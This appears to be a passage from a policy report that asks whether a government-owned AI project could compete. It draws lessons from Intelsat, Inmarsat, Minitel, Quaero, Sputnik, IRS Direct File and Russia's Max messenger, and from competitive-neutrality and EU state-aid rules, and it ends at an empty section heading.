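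Inmarsat's council therefore moved the telephone project into a separate company, ICO, in which Inmarsat kept a minority stake. In 1996, the council also rejected a satellite navigation service because many members would not put in more capital. Sagar reports a view that losing the telephone project cost Inmarsat a valuable opportunity. But Iridium and ICO both filed for bankruptcy in 1999, so the reluctant members may have saved a lot of money.

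In this dispute, Inmarsat's members wouldn't finance a new product that only some of them wanted, even though Inmarsat had paying customers and growing revenue. A public AI project could face the same problem, since it would have to ask for a larger sum with each generation of models.

The members decided in 1998 to turn Inmarsat into an ordinary company that could sell shares and limit its owners' liability. Smaller countries worried that a company seeking profit might neglect remote areas, and everyone wanted the distress service to continue. The agreement protected it in three ways:

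- A small intergovernmental body, IMSO, remained to supervise the company.
- IMSO received a special share, with which it could veto changes to the parts of the company's constitution that protected the safety service.
- A contract under English law let IMSO ask a court to make the company perform its duties. The company had to pay £300,000 a year towards IMSO's costs and provide another £100,000 for enforcement.

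The published contract, IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2026), also has sections on charges and the company's voluntary winding up. The business changed hands on 15 April 1999, when the organisation had 86 member states, according to IMSO's *Today marks the 25th anniversary of a pivotal moment in maritime history* (2024). Lyall (2004), a lawyer at the University of Aberdeen, still had doubts about commercial ownership of both satellite systems.

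A government that sold or licensed out an AI project could use the same tools to protect a public service, such as cheap access for hospitals. The duty would have to be about as easy to define as the duty to carry distress calls, because a court can order a company to keep a line open much more easily than to maintain a model's quality.

### How Intelsat lost its protected market

Intelsat's early success depended partly on rules that kept rivals out. The United States allowed no other American company to run an international commercial satellite system until 1984. From 1971 to 1988, the FCC also made AT&T divide its transatlantic traffic fairly evenly between satellites and cables, which guaranteed Intelsat a large customer. Johnson estimates that AT&T and its foreign partners used about 40% of Intelsat's full-time circuits.

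Many other governments also had a reason to protect Intelsat. About 71% of the signatories were also the regulators that decided which satellite companies could operate in their countries. Rival companies said that some of these regulators licensed only ground stations that used Intelsat or refused to connect competitors to the telephone network.

Regional satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1980s, but fibre-optic cables hurt its telephone business more. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach an Intelsat satellite and return to the ground, so a caller waited an extra half-second for a reply and sometimes heard an echo. Cables removed both problems. The first transatlantic fibre cable could carry about all the telephone traffic expected between the United States and Western Europe in 1990. Cables reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996.

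Intelsat's rules made it hard to compete with the new cables on price. Article V(d) of its agreement required it to charge all customers the same price for the same kind of service, so it couldn't cut prices only on routes that had cables. At the end of 1987, 58% of its telephone and data circuits ran between North America and either Western Europe or Japan, Hong Kong and Korea, the routes where companies were laying the new cables.

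Suppose Intelsat had needed to cut prices by 20% on those routes to keep its traffic. If revenue was spread evenly over the circuits, cutting prices only there would have cost it about $50 million a year. The uniform-price rule would have required the same cut everywhere, which would have cost about $85 million a year.

Johnson describes one way Intelsat got around the rule. It offered everyone digital circuits that carried several calls at once, which suited only the busy routes. But when it offered a 50% discount on digital services in the Caribbean, critics accused it of trying to drive out a new competitor, and COMSAT withdrew the offer under pressure from US agencies.

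The uniform price did help poorer countries, which had few alternatives to Intelsat and would probably have paid more if it had set prices route by route. As competition forced prices down on busy routes, poorer countries got the same reductions. Forethought gives this as one reason richer members stopped supporting the organisation.

Intelsat was also slow to make decisions. Members settled 95% of them by consensus, which Pelton presents as a strength, but by the 1990s COMSAT was complaining that seeking consensus prevented a quick response to the market. Rivals replied that Intelsat could move quickly when it wanted to. It expected to finish buying one television satellite in three months instead of the usual six to twelve.

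The same rivals complained that Intelsat paid no tax on its earnings, was immune from lawsuits and could review their business plans before they launched. They found support in Congress, where a 1998 committee report describes a bill that would have restricted Inmarsat's access to the American market if it did not privatise by January 2001, and Intelsat's if it did not do so by January 2002. That bill did not become law, but Congress passed another with a similar aim in 2000. The United States had also lost much of its reason to win friends through satellites when the Cold War ended, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

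Intelsat's market share fell well before its sales did. GAO found in 1996 that its telephone sales were still growing, although its share of international calls had fallen considerably. A public AI project's revenue might likewise grow for years while private labs moved further ahead.

### What the precedent says about an AI project

Intelsat and Inmarsat are good evidence that states can jointly own a business that charges for a service and pays its owners. They are weaker evidence that such a business could compete with Anthropic or OpenAI. Each worked best when it had almost no competitors, and its owners were large customers that could pass the cost on to the public.

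That last advantage would be hard to reproduce for a public AI model. Telephone companies could pay Intelsat with the money from their customers' bills, but government departments would have to buy access out of their yearly appropriations.

The product was also unusually stable. The cost of satellite capacity fell to about a hundredth of its original level in Intelsat's first two decades, but a telephone circuit in 1987 did much the same job as one in 1965, so a satellite could stay useful for many years. An AI model can lose its customers to a better one within months, and a project that needed its members' consensus for each new product might not replace the model in time.

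Neither organisation shows whether a public body can learn from its users. Intelsat could see how many circuits each country used, but callers complained to their telephone companies. It already knew about their main complaint, the delay on calls, and could not fix it without moving its satellites closer to the Earth. An AI project that sold its model wholesale could learn more, because it would process every request and could study the requests if its contracts allowed. The companies selling the model to the public might still keep the ratings and complaints to themselves.

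Intelsat's direct customers, the signatories and other participants, met each year to forecast how much traffic they would have, and they regularly predicted too much. For 1993, Intelsat's director general expected only 74% of the satellite use that they had forecast. Johnson suggests that some carriers exaggerated so that Intelsat would build spare capacity, which they could use if a cable broke. Those carriers would have had the spare capacity to themselves when they needed it, but every member would have shared the cost. Governments that jointly owned an AI project would have a similar reason to exaggerate how much computing power they needed.

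Forethought thinks that Intelsat, despite the differences between satellites and AI, is a useful model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Its main reason is that the United States chose to share a valuable and strategically important technology that it could have built alone, and that both it and its allies gained. The founders also reached the first agreements quickly, two years after the American law of 1962, because they negotiated in a small group and left the hardest questions for later.

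Forethought argues that some of the differences between AGI and satellites would help. AGI could be worth so much more than satellites that a small share would be enough to attract members. The United States also relies on allies for AI in a way it did not for satellites, since Taiwan makes the leading chips and a Dutch company makes machines needed to produce them. This gives the allies more bargaining power, though it could slow negotiations. Forethought sees the military uses of AGI as a greater obstacle, which members might overcome by limiting full access to a few close allies.

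These are mostly reasons to think governments could agree on a project. They don't show that customers would choose its product. Forethought's account focuses on Intelsat's early years, before it had serious competition. In 1964, the United States could decide who would run international satellites before anyone had a commercial service. Private AI labs already have more than a billion users between them, so a new public project would enter a market more like the one Intelsat faced in the 1990s, unless its members restricted the private labs or agreed to buy from the project even when a rival's model was better.

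## State-backed consumer products from Minitel to Sputnik

Intelsat and Inmarsat sold mainly to telephone companies and station operators, so they rarely had to persuade ordinary people to choose them, but other state ventures did. France built an online service that millions of people used a decade before the web, while Russia's state search engine never won 1% of its market. The United States built tax software that its users liked, then withdrew it after two filing seasons.

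### Minitel and the free terminal

In the late 1970s, France had one of the worst telephone networks in the industrialised world. A 1978 report to the French president proposed linking telephones to computers, partly because French leaders feared dependence on American technology. The state telephone monopoly, later called France Télécom, released Minitel to the public in 1983. Minitel was a small terminal, with a screen and keyboard, that plugged into the telephone socket and displayed pages of text from distant computers.

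Minitel needed both users and service providers, and neither group would join without the other. The telephone monopoly therefore gave its subscribers the basic terminal free and put the national telephone directory online as the first service. *Le Minitel* (Lemaire, 2004), a student paper that draws on an interview with the project's chief, puts the total investment at about FF 20 billion (€3 billion), of which some FF 7 billion paid for seven million terminals.

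Outside organisations supplied most of the other services. A newspaper, a bank or the state railway ran its own server, and the telephone company handled the money through a system called the Kiosk:

1. The user dialled a number such as 3615 and typed the name of a service.
2. The network connected the terminal to that service's server and timed the session.
3. The charge appeared on the user's ordinary telephone bill, which did not show which services they had visited.
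4. The telephone company kept a share and paid the rest to the service's owner.

IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* puts the company's share at a third and compares the Kiosk to today's app stores. The Kiosk let small firms charge a few francs at a time without taking card payments or collecting debts.

The table uses figures from the OECD's *France’s Experience with the Minitel* (1998), a study by an organisation of mostly rich countries.

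| October of | Terminals | Services | Hours of use a year, without the directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.9 million | 1,889 | not known |
| 1989 | 5.1 million | 12,377 | 70 million |
| 1993 | 6.5 million | 23,227 | 90 million |
| 1997 | 6.2 million | 25,201 | 83 million |

Minitel's sales reached FF 6.6 billion (€1 billion) in 1995. The directory accounted for another 23 million hours of use in 1993, so people used the average terminal for about 20 minutes a week, mostly for short tasks such as looking up a number or checking a bank balance. Even so, 1.2 million French households bought something through Minitel in 1994, compared with 800,000 American households that did so over the internet.

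It is less clear whether Minitel made money. In 1989, a government inspector concluded that it was not breaking even. The minister replied that the inspector should have counted the benefits to the rest of the economy, which the minister put at FF 5 billion for 1988. France Télécom later said it had recovered its investment in ten years. But its Kiosk income from 1990 to 1993 was only FF 9.7 billion, so it was probably also counting other gains, such as savings on printed directories.

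Britain and Germany had similar systems that attracted far fewer people. Both systems kept all content on a central computer under the telephone authority, which left little room for small firms with odd ideas. Lemaire adds that Germans had to buy a terminal that was almost a full computer and at first had few services to use it for. *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* (2020), a history of early networks, also stresses that no other state invested as heavily in making its system succeed.

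The French monopoly also faced no competing network and could subsidise Minitel from its telephone business for years, advantages that a public AI project would lack.

### Why Minitel could not follow the web

Complaints from Minitel's users did reach its engineers. In late 1984, the engineers added a feature that saved the last page a person had visited. Newspapers, which saw Minitel as a competitor, warned of state surveillance, and people returned about 3,000 terminals in protest. The telephone company soon dropped the feature.

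However, the Kiosk rewarded services for taking up people's time. On a timetable service that charged FF 60 an hour, a six-minute search would cost the user FF 6. A better design that cut the search to two minutes would reduce that to FF 2, so the service would need three times as many searches to earn the same money. Chat rooms for flirting, which accounted for about half of consumer calls in 1987, often employed young men who posed as women to keep customers online. An AI developer that charges by the token has a similar reason to prefer long answers.

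In France Télécom's surveys from 1994, 57% of people thought Minitel cost too much, and 82% wanted it to be faster. The company couldn't fix these problems cheaply. Its engineers had designed the basic terminal to need no maintenance, and it could not take software updates, so almost any improvement required a new terminal. Replacing 6.5 million terminals at FF 1,000 each would have cost about as much as all the system's users spent in a year.

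Minitel also lacked a proper email service, and email became one of the main reasons French people joined the internet. The OECD notes that the lack of email had protected the postal and telephone services from competition. Many of the companies on Minitel wanted to keep the network because it gave them a reliable income and protected them from rivals on the web.

Minitel use fell to 65 million hours in 2000, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Minitel* (2001). France Télécom closed the system in 2012. The French prime minister had warned in 1997 that Minitel could hold back newer technology. In 1995, only 14% of French homes had a personal computer, compared with 26% of American homes. But the share was about the same in Italy and lower in Spain, and neither country had anything like Minitel, so Minitel can't fully explain France's low share.

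An AI developer can replace a model on its own servers without changing users' devices, so it would avoid the problem of the fixed terminal. It could still repeat the mistake with email if its owner delayed an improvement to protect another public service.

### Quaero, a search engine that became a research programme

In 2005, President Jacques Chirac announced Quaero, a Franco-German search project that he presented as Europe's answer to Google and Yahoo. By December 2006, Germany had left to start its own programme, Theseus, and a German ministry spokesman said the joint consortium was over, as DW's *Taking on Google* (2006) reports.

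Accounts of the split differ, but in all of them the partners had announced a product before they agreed what it was. Another ministry spokesperson, quoted in the Mail & Guardian, said, "The French wanted a search engine. We wanted something else." According to Opinions Libres' *Les faux semblants de Quaero* (2008), the Theseus website said the French had asked for the separation. The blog post *BPN 1035 EC authorises aid QUAERO* (2008) blames project managers from France's Thomson and Germany's Bertelsmann, who could not work together.

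In March 2008, the European Commission approved €99 million of French aid for Quaero, half the cost of a five-year programme with 23 partners led by Thomson. It did so partly because it did not expect the aid to give Thomson any market power, which suggests that it did not see Quaero as a serious challenger to Google. Germany had already received approval to spend €120 million on Theseus.

By then, Quaero was mostly funding research on speech, images and video. Each partner could decide whether to turn its results into products. France Télécom and Thomson together received €38 million of the aid. Exalead, the partner with a public search engine, received €9.6 million, but it made its money from business software and treated the public engine partly as a showcase. By one measure, which probably covered only the United States, that engine had 40,000 visitors a month.

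Quaero's partners got feedback by testing prototypes and used the results to set their research priorities, according to *Quaero*, a page by KIT, a German university that took part. They could learn from these tests whether software recognised speech correctly, but not whether people would use it instead of Google.

After nearly three years, Quaero had produced 20 patent applications, almost 300 scientific papers and some useful tools, according to Worldcrunch's *Quaero, Europe's answer to Google, still searching for results*. Radio France used one of the tools to measure how long politicians spoke on air. The programme ended in December 2013, according to Wikipedia.

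Quaero is therefore weak evidence that a state can't compete with Google, because it never released a search engine of its own for the public to try. It is better evidence that a project with many partners can lose focus on its product before the work begins. The aid also averaged only €20 million a year. Microsoft, a private company with much more money, had spent billions of dollars on search by 2008 and was still losing market share to Google.

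### Sputnik against Yandex and Google

Russia's government had wanted its own search engine since 2008, when critical reports about the war with Georgia featured prominently in search results, according to The Moscow Times' *Rostelecom to launch search engine as Kremlin expands its clout*. Rostelecom, the state telephone company, hired engineers from leading Russian internet firms and built one, Sputnik, for less than $42 million. It planned to make Sputnik the default in state companies and government departments, according to the same newspaper's *State-Run Search Engine to Launch in Spring*. The state employed about a quarter of Russian workers, so this could have given Sputnik many users.

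Sputnik handled 141,800 searches on 22 May 2014, the day it opened. A week later, the daily figure was 16,500, or 0.01% of the Russian market, according to Bodner (2014), in *Test*. Yandex, the market leader, had 62% and Google 27%, according to Digital TV Europe's *Rostelecom to begin testing new ‘national’ search engine* (2014). Yandex was therefore handling around 6,000 searches for each one on Sputnik.

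Sputnik received so few searches that it had little of the click data that had helped Cliqz with rare queries. But its visitors had two good free alternatives, so they might have left even if Sputnik's results had been just as good.

Sputnik took in 136.6 million roubles in 2014 and lost 150.5 million, so its income covered less than half of its costs. In April 2016, it sent only about 3,400 visitors a day to other sites, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin search engine Sputnik could close after massive losses* (2017). Rostelecom considered moving the business into data analysis, where it already had government contracts, and closed the search engine in 2020.

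Russia had a successful search engine of its own, Yandex. Its share of the Russian search market had risen to about 70% by April 2026, although the government had not restricted Google's search business, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex captures 70% of Russia’s search market, outpacing Google* (2026). Yandex was a private company, but in 2009 the state-controlled bank Sberbank received a special share that let it block the sale of a large stake. The government therefore had some control over the market leader without having to build a rival, which may be one reason it didn't try harder to make people use Sputnik.

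### Direct File and its satisfied users

For decades, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had agreed to stay out of tax preparation, which left the market to private companies. In 2024, it began a trial of Direct File, a free website where people could complete their federal tax return and file it directly with the agency. IRS staff built the site with help from employees on loan from another federal agency.

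The trial of Direct File covered 12 states, and the IRS accepted 140,803 returns, according to the US Treasury's *Replacement of Direct File* (2025). In 2025, the service expanded to 25 states and handled more kinds of income, deductions and credits. The number of returns rose to 296,531, according to the *Journal of Accountancy* article *IRS ends Direct File, shifts focus to Free File upgrades*.

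Route Fifty's *Direct File is 'beloved by its users,' internal IRS report says* (2025) describes a report in which 94% of users rated their experience with Direct File "excellent" or "above average". This suggests that governments can build a product people like, but the ratings seem to come mainly from people who finished their returns. TIGTA (2026), the Treasury's watchdog for the tax agency, found that 751,000 people registered in 2025 but 59% of them did not file through the service. Some may have had circumstances it didn't cover, and others may have disliked it.

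The IRS estimated that 32 million taxpayers would be eligible for Direct File, but only about 2% registered. The service's managers blamed a lack of outreach and confusing news coverage. In February 2025, Elon Musk posted that its team had been "deleted", and use fell, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025).

Direct File cost about $41 million in its second season, or $138 for each accepted return. The National Taxpayers Union's *Goodbye and good riddance to Direct File* (2025) argues that its benefits never outweighed its costs. Merici Vinton, the project's former deputy, replies that the government ended it before it could reach a large scale.

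The cost per return depends on how much of the total cost was fixed. Before the 2024 election, the team's projections implied between 500,000 and 2 million returns for the second season, according to Economic Security Project's *Direct File usage and cost levels*. If the total cost had stayed at $41 million, 2 million returns would have cost about $20 each. But between the two seasons the cost grew by $16.4 million and the number of returns by about 156,000, or about $105 for each additional return. Some of that money paid for features and new states that would also have served later users, so Vinton may still be right.

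Even Direct File's total cost is uncertain. According to Accounting Today's *IRS overestimated Direct File costs before ending program*, TIGTA put spending for fiscal 2025 at only $16.2 million by May, against an estimate of $61.2 million, but the $16.2 million excludes support staff and identity checks.

Tax software gets one full test a year. Katie Aloisi, Direct File's principal designer, said that the team began work on the next version the day it launched the current one, according to *IRS Direct File Sees Higher Scores Among Users*. The head of the IRS announced that Direct File would be permanent a year before the team broke up, according to Thomson Reuters' *Most Direct File users had positive experience this tax season* (2025). In 2025, officials told the team to stop preparing for the following season, and most of its members left the IRS. In October, the Treasury told Congress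 that the IRS would suspend Direct File and recommended strengthening Free File, under which private companies offer free software to some taxpayers.

Direct File was ended despite its users' approval, partly because they made up only about 0.2% of taxpayers who filed. The private companies and politicians who opposed the service had a strong interest in ending it.

### Max and use imposed by law

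Russia has relied more on compulsion to spread Max, a messaging app from the state-controlled company VK. Since 1 September 2025, sellers have had to preinstall it on every smartphone and tablet sold in the country, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian state Max messenger mandatory across all devices* (2025). Schools and universities had to move their communications to it. The government threatened housing associations with heavy fines if they did not switch, and some people reported that they could not use the state services website without Max, according to *Russia*, an account of the country's internet controls.

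The authorities also blocked two of Max's rivals, Signal in August 2024 and WhatsApp in February 2026, and began mass blocking of a third, Telegram, in March 2026, according to InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026).

In February 2026, Max had 77.5 million monthly users in Russia, compared with Telegram's 95.7 million. By July, it had the largest monthly audience of any messenger in the country, according to Vedomosti's *Max стал крупнейшим мессенджером по месячному охвату в России* (2026). In October, Vishnevskaya (2026) reported in *Новый рекорд*, an article for the state outlet RT, that Max had more than 90 million daily users and carried 1.9 billion messages a day. That is about 21 messages per daily user, so people do more than install the app.

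A digital affairs official in Tatarstan, a Russian region, conceded that Max owed its audience to the restrictions. But he argued that so many people would not use it if it were wholly inconvenient, as Vechernyaya Kazan's *В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров* (2026) reports. This is weak evidence of quality. Suppose a share q of people would choose an app freely, and the law brings in a share m of everyone else. The share who use it is then

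q + (1 − q) × m.

If m is 90%, an app that 20% of people would choose has 92% of the population as users, and one that 60% would choose has 96%. Tripling the app's appeal would therefore raise use by only four percentage points. Rostelecom learned much more about what people thought of Sputnik from its tiny market share.

Compulsory use still produces some feedback. VK can see when calls fail or the app crashes, and it can run A/B tests. It can also track users in detail and change the tracking for individual accounts, according to Meduza's *Russia’s state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils individual* (2026). But VK can't learn much from how many people stay when they have to use the app, and those who distrust it may not say frankly what they think.

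People may also use a compulsory product only for the tasks that require it. According to a source quoted by The Insider, companies in Iran must use the app Rubika to take part in government tenders, but people get round the state's blocks to use WhatsApp and Telegram in everyday life. If a government required people to use its AI assistant for official business, it could collect millions of questions about permits and benefits but might learn almost nothing about what people would ask an assistant they had chosen.

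### Conditions for success

| | Paid for and built by | Largest known use | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitel | Telephone monopoly, with services from outside firms | 6.5 million terminals | Lost users to the web and closed in 2012 |
| Quaero | French state and industrial partners | No mass product | Programme ended in 2013 |
| Sputnik | State telephone company | Under 1% of Russian searches | Closed in 2020 |
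| Direct File | US tax agency | 296,531 returns in a season | Suspended in 2025 |
| Max | State-controlled company VK | Over 90 million daily users | Still running |

Minitel offered people something they could not get elsewhere, while Sputnik entered a market where two companies already offered good search engines. A public AI assistant would now be in a position closer to Sputnik's. It might do better with tasks for which the state has information or authority that private labs lack, as Direct File did with tax returns.

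A good product also needs to reach people. Minitel's owner gave everyone a terminal and advertised it on television, but most people who could have used Direct File never signed up. The Bing experiment suggested that a government could gain more by getting people to try its assistant than by slightly improving the model. However, Lemaire reports that the European Commission has opposed publicly funded giveaways like Minitel's, so a government might not be able to copy that method.

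Outsiders could also supply services on Minitel and earn money from them, so its success did not depend on officials guessing what people wanted. Its backers gave it at least ten years to earn back its cost, whereas Direct File had two tax seasons. Quaero had five years of funding but no agreed product.

These comparisons rest on five cases that are well known because they were ambitious, controversial or both. They leave out ordinary government software that people use without thinking about who made it. The cases also differ in country, decade and purpose, so no single condition explains the results. A fairer test would compare each state product with the private ones that entered the same market at the same time. Many of those private products also failed. Cliqz, for example, shut down in the same year as Sputnik.

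## Rules on governments that compete with private firms

Direct File's private rivals opposed it through politics. In many countries, companies can also appeal to competitive neutrality, the principle that state ownership should not give a seller an advantage over private rivals. Rules based on this principle rarely stop a government from selling, but they can force it to charge more, and a dispute over them can end a product that people use.

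In May 2021, the OECD adopted a recommendation that governments give all enterprises a level playing field, whether the state acts as an owner, regulator or market participant. The OECD's *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit* explains the recommendation. An enterprise is anyone who offers goods or services on a market, whatever their legal form, so a non-profit laboratory that sold access to a model would count. The table applies the main points to a public AI project.

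| Possible advantage | Example | Neutral treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of capital | Borrowing at the government's interest rate | Add the difference to the project's costs |
| Tax | No tax on profits | Pay the tax, or include it in prices |
| Regulation | Exemption from safety rules for private labs | Apply the same rules to both |
| Subsidy | Grants that cover losses on sales | Fund it on market terms, or justify the exception |
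| Public-service duty | Payment for serving schools | Pay no more than the duty reasonably costs |

A public project can also have an advantage in information, for instance if it is allowed to train on officials' requests and private labs are not. Australia, whose practice the OECD uses as a model, removes such an advantage if possible and otherwise adds its estimated value to the seller's costs. Rivals could therefore have grounds to complain about the usage data that would help a public project catch up.

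The recommendation is not a law, and it allows exceptions for public policy. Calvet Bademunt and Flaherty (2021), in *The Promotion of Competitive Neutrality by Competition Authorities*, found that most countries' competition laws have no specific provisions on public support, so most competition authorities can do little about it.

### A neutral price for a $10 billion data centre

Suppose a public project borrows $10 billion for a data centre and writes it off over five years in equal yearly payments. At an interest rate r, it pays

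$10 billion × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−5)

each year. That is $2.25 billion at 4%, roughly what a government might pay, and $2.77 billion at 12%, which a private lab's investors might demand. (Both rates are assumptions.) A neutral price has to cover the higher figure, so it includes roughly 23% more capital cost than the state actually pays.

If customers pay the neutral price, the project collects about $0.5 billion a year more than its real costs, but it can no longer use cheap borrowing to undercut private labs. If capital makes up 60% of its costs, the adjustment raises its price by about 14%. That increase could matter against a lab with a similar model, but it matters much less against open models, which are so much cheaper than closed ones that cheap borrowing alone would not have closed the gap.

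How the project divides its training costs could affect the price far more. Suppose it spends $6 billion a year on training and $4 billion on serving users, half of them officials and half paying customers. If the customers cover half of all costs, they pay $5 billion. If they cover only the costs that would disappear without them, which are half the cost of serving users, they pay $2 billion, or 60% less.

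The OECD accepts the second method in some cases. If a government builds a railway to connect a remote community, a freight company that uses the spare capacity only has to pay the extra cost it causes. A government that needed an AI model for its own work could likewise argue that commercial users shouldn't have to cover the cost of training. Private labs would surely object, because they have to recover their own training costs.

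Australia's company regulator faced a similar complaint in 2001 about its document-scanning unit, which sold spare capacity to outside customers. Investigators cleared the unit because its prices covered a share of common costs and a commercial return overall, even if not on every contract. They also noted that outside work helped the regulator build expertise for its main job. A public AI project could similarly defend taking paying customers by arguing that they provide deployment experience.

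### State aid in the European Union

EU law makes many of these rules binding. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union generally prohibits support from a member state's resources that favours particular enterprises, threatens to distort competition and affects trade between member states. The European Commission can approve support whose public benefits outweigh the harm, as it did with French aid for Quaero.

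Funding is not aid if a private investor would have provided it on the same terms. The Commission can check this in four ways:

- Private investors put in a significant share at the same time, with the same risks and rewards.
- The government chose the recipient or buyer through an open, competitive tender.
- The terms match those of similar private deals.
- The expected return is at least what a private investor would require for the risk.

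A government could cite Safe Superintelligence as evidence that private investors will fund a laboratory with no revenue. But those investors expect to profit eventually, so the comparison would not help a project that planned to give its models away. Private donations to a non-profit such as the European Future AI Initiative's laboratory would not help either, because donors do not expect a return.

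A government can also pay an enterprise to provide a public service. The EU's Court of Justice set out four conditions in its Altmark judgment of 2003, and a payment that meets all of them is not state aid:

1. The enterprise has a clearly defined public-service duty.
2. The government sets an objective and transparent method for calculating the payment in advance.
3. The payment does not exceed the cost of the duty, after subtracting income from users and adding a reasonable profit.
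4. The government either chooses the provider through a tender that finds the lowest cost to the community, or bases the payment on the costs of a typical, well-run company.

Suppose an assistant for small schools costs €50 million a year and earns €10 million in fees, and a reasonable profit would be €3 million. The government can pay up to €43 million. If it paid €60 million, the project could use the extra €17 million to sell a different product below cost. The case against Deutsche Post raised a similar concern, and the OECD reports that the company was found to have charged predatory prices for business parcels.

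A payment that fails the Altmark test can still be approved as state aid, but a competitor may challenge the approval in court. In 2022, the Commission approved the Czech Republic's compensation to its post office for serving the whole country, and a rival parcel company sued to overturn the decision, according to Lexxion's *Compensation for the Net Extra Costs of Public Service Obligations*.

The first Altmark condition, which requires a clearly defined public service duty, would be difficult to apply to AI. A postal duty can stay much the same for years, while a model may gain new abilities every few months. A narrow definition of the duty would soon be out of date, and a broad one would give rivals more grounds for a challenge.

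### BBC Jam

BBC Jam offered free online lessons to children aged five to 16. The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, paid for it from the licence fee, a charge on households that watch television. The British government and the European Commission approved it in 2003, and it went online in 2006. Its budget was £150 million, including £45 million for work by private producers, according to The Register's *Beeb shuts down Jam education website* (2007).

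Education companies complained to the Commission that the licence fee gave the BBC an unlawful advantage, according to Tes' *BBC Jam forced off internet* (2007). They also alleged that BBC Jam had broken the conditions of its approval. The BBC Trust, which then oversaw the broadcaster, suspended the service on 20 March 2007, when it had 170,000 registered users. The Trust's statement, reproduced in *BBC Trust suspends BBC Jam*, mentions allegations but no ruling against the service.

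The Trust asked for new proposals within three months, and these would have to pass a public consultation and an assessment of their effect on the market. Children lost the work they had saved on the site. *BBC in pickle over recovery from jam project* (informitv, 2008) reports that by October 2008 the BBC had abandoned Jam and was looking for a commercial outlet that might recover some of the £96 million it had spent. The spending came to about £565 for each registered user, though the service was still incomplete when it closed.

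The closure also hurt private firms, because some independent producers had relied on work from the BBC. The chair of Scotland's Educational Broadcasting Council said that losing the service would be a "major disaster", according to Tes' *Online service Jammed*. The blog post *BBC Jam closes today* (2007) calls the closure a waste of public money. But it adds that teachers were already doing more with cheap video cameras and general websites than Jam's planners had imagined, so the market may have been starting to meet part of the need.

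A free AI tutor from a public project could face the same complaint from companies that sell tutoring software. BBC Jam was suspended even though it was free and had been approved in advance. A suspension would also cut off the user feedback that was one reason to offer the tutor.

### Complaints in Australia

Australia relies on complaints. Anyone with an interest can ask a small office within the Productivity Commission, the government's independent research body, to investigate a federal business. The office then advises the Treasurer, who doesn't have to accept its findings (Productivity Commission's *Competitive neutrality complaints*).

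Australia's public nuclear research organisation set up a company called PETNET, lent it A$10 million and later turned the loans into shares, which ended the interest payments. A private competitor complained in 2011 after PETNET won a contract to supply public hospitals. The Australian Government Competitive Neutrality Complaints Office found that PETNET could expect to earn 5.3% a year over ten years, or 9.2% over 15, against a target of 13.5%. It concluded that PETNET had breached competitive neutrality policy.

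Australia generally gives a new government business around ten years to reach its target return, and longer if the business needs a lot of capital. An AI project would probably replace its chips at least twice in that time. Its managers would have to forecast sales of models they had not yet designed, and a rival could easily dispute the forecast.

Even a successful complaint may change little. The Productivity Commission's *Revitalising National Competition Policy* (2024) counts 18 reports since 1998 and notes that businesses face no penalty for ignoring them. The office also can't compel anyone to give it information. A complaint about NBN Co, the state-owned broadband network, dated from October 2020, according to *Release of NBN competitive neutrality final report* (Todesco, 2022). In November 2022, the office published its finding that NBN Co had a A$300 million advantage from cheap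 borrowing. Almost two years later, the office knew of no response. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

Australia's federal and state governments have since agreed on stricter rules. According to Mallesons' *Managing government business*, they must publish investigation reports, and a government that wants to keep an advantage for its business must show that the public benefits outweigh the costs and that no less restrictive method would work as well. They have until 31 December 2026 to implement the rules. The federal government will keep its existing complaints office, according to the Australian Government's *National Competition Principles* (2026).

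### The Federal Reserve's prices

The United States has no general rule on competitive neutrality, but Congress has written rules for particular services. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, competes with private firms to process payments between banks. It used to do this free for its member banks, while other banks had no direct access. The Monetary Control Act of 1980 opened the services to all deposit-taking institutions and required the Federal Reserve to charge for them.

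The Federal Reserve's service fees must recover all direct and indirect costs over the long run. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Priced Services*, they must also cover the taxes a private firm would have paid and the profit it would have earned. Compliance Alliance reports that the regional Reserve Banks expected to recover 97.1% of their costs for 2022, including $19.4 million for these hypothetical taxes, profits and other private-sector costs. The law allows a shortfall in one year if the banks make it up later.

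The Federal Reserve has sold payment services under this rule for more than 40 years, so a public body can charge as if it were private and still keep customers. But banks need payments processed every day, and the service changes slowly. An AI project that failed to cover its costs one year might not be able to make up the shortfall later, because customers could have moved to a newer model.

Congress could impose a similar rule on an American AI project. Without one, the project could charge less than its costs for as long as Congress was willing to pay the difference.

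### Treaty bodies and trade agreements

It is less clear whether these rules would bind a project that several countries owned through a treaty. The OECD's definition covers every level of a state, from central to municipal government, but does not mention bodies that states own jointly. Australia faced a small version of this problem with a road research company whose ten members represented different governments and a local government association. Each jurisdiction had its own neutrality policy, and the Productivity Commission says it took considerable effort to decide how to handle a complaint.

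The founders of an AI project could settle the question in their treaty, either by adopting neutrality rules or by granting the project immunity. But immunity from lawsuits did not protect Intelsat from pressure to privatise. EU states that joined the project would probably still have to follow state-aid rules when they contributed money, since it would come from state resources.

A project funded by a government outside the EU could face the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which came into force in 2023. It lets the European Commission investigate subsidies from non-EU governments to companies doing business in the EU. According to the OECD, bidders for public contracts worth at least €250 million must report foreign government funding from the previous three years. If the Commission finds that a subsidy distorts competition and its benefits do not make up for this, it can require changes or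 block the deal.

The CPTPP, a Trans-Pacific trade pact, and the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada both prohibit governments from helping their own enterprises on non-commercial terms if this harms another member's interests. The North American agreement also bans some kinds of help even without proof of harm, such as turning a state enterprise's debt into shares when a private investor would not normally do so. If an AI project owned by one of the three North American governments couldn't repay its loans for chips, that government might not be able to rescue it this way.

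These chapters let a member ask another for details of its support, but the OECD notes that the finances of another country's state enterprise can be hard to judge. World Trade Organization members must also report their subsidies, but the share that did so fell from 75% in 1995 to 35% in 2021. A government that wanted to complain about a jointly owned project might also have trouble establishing which owner was responsible.

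### Protecting competitors without blocking public services

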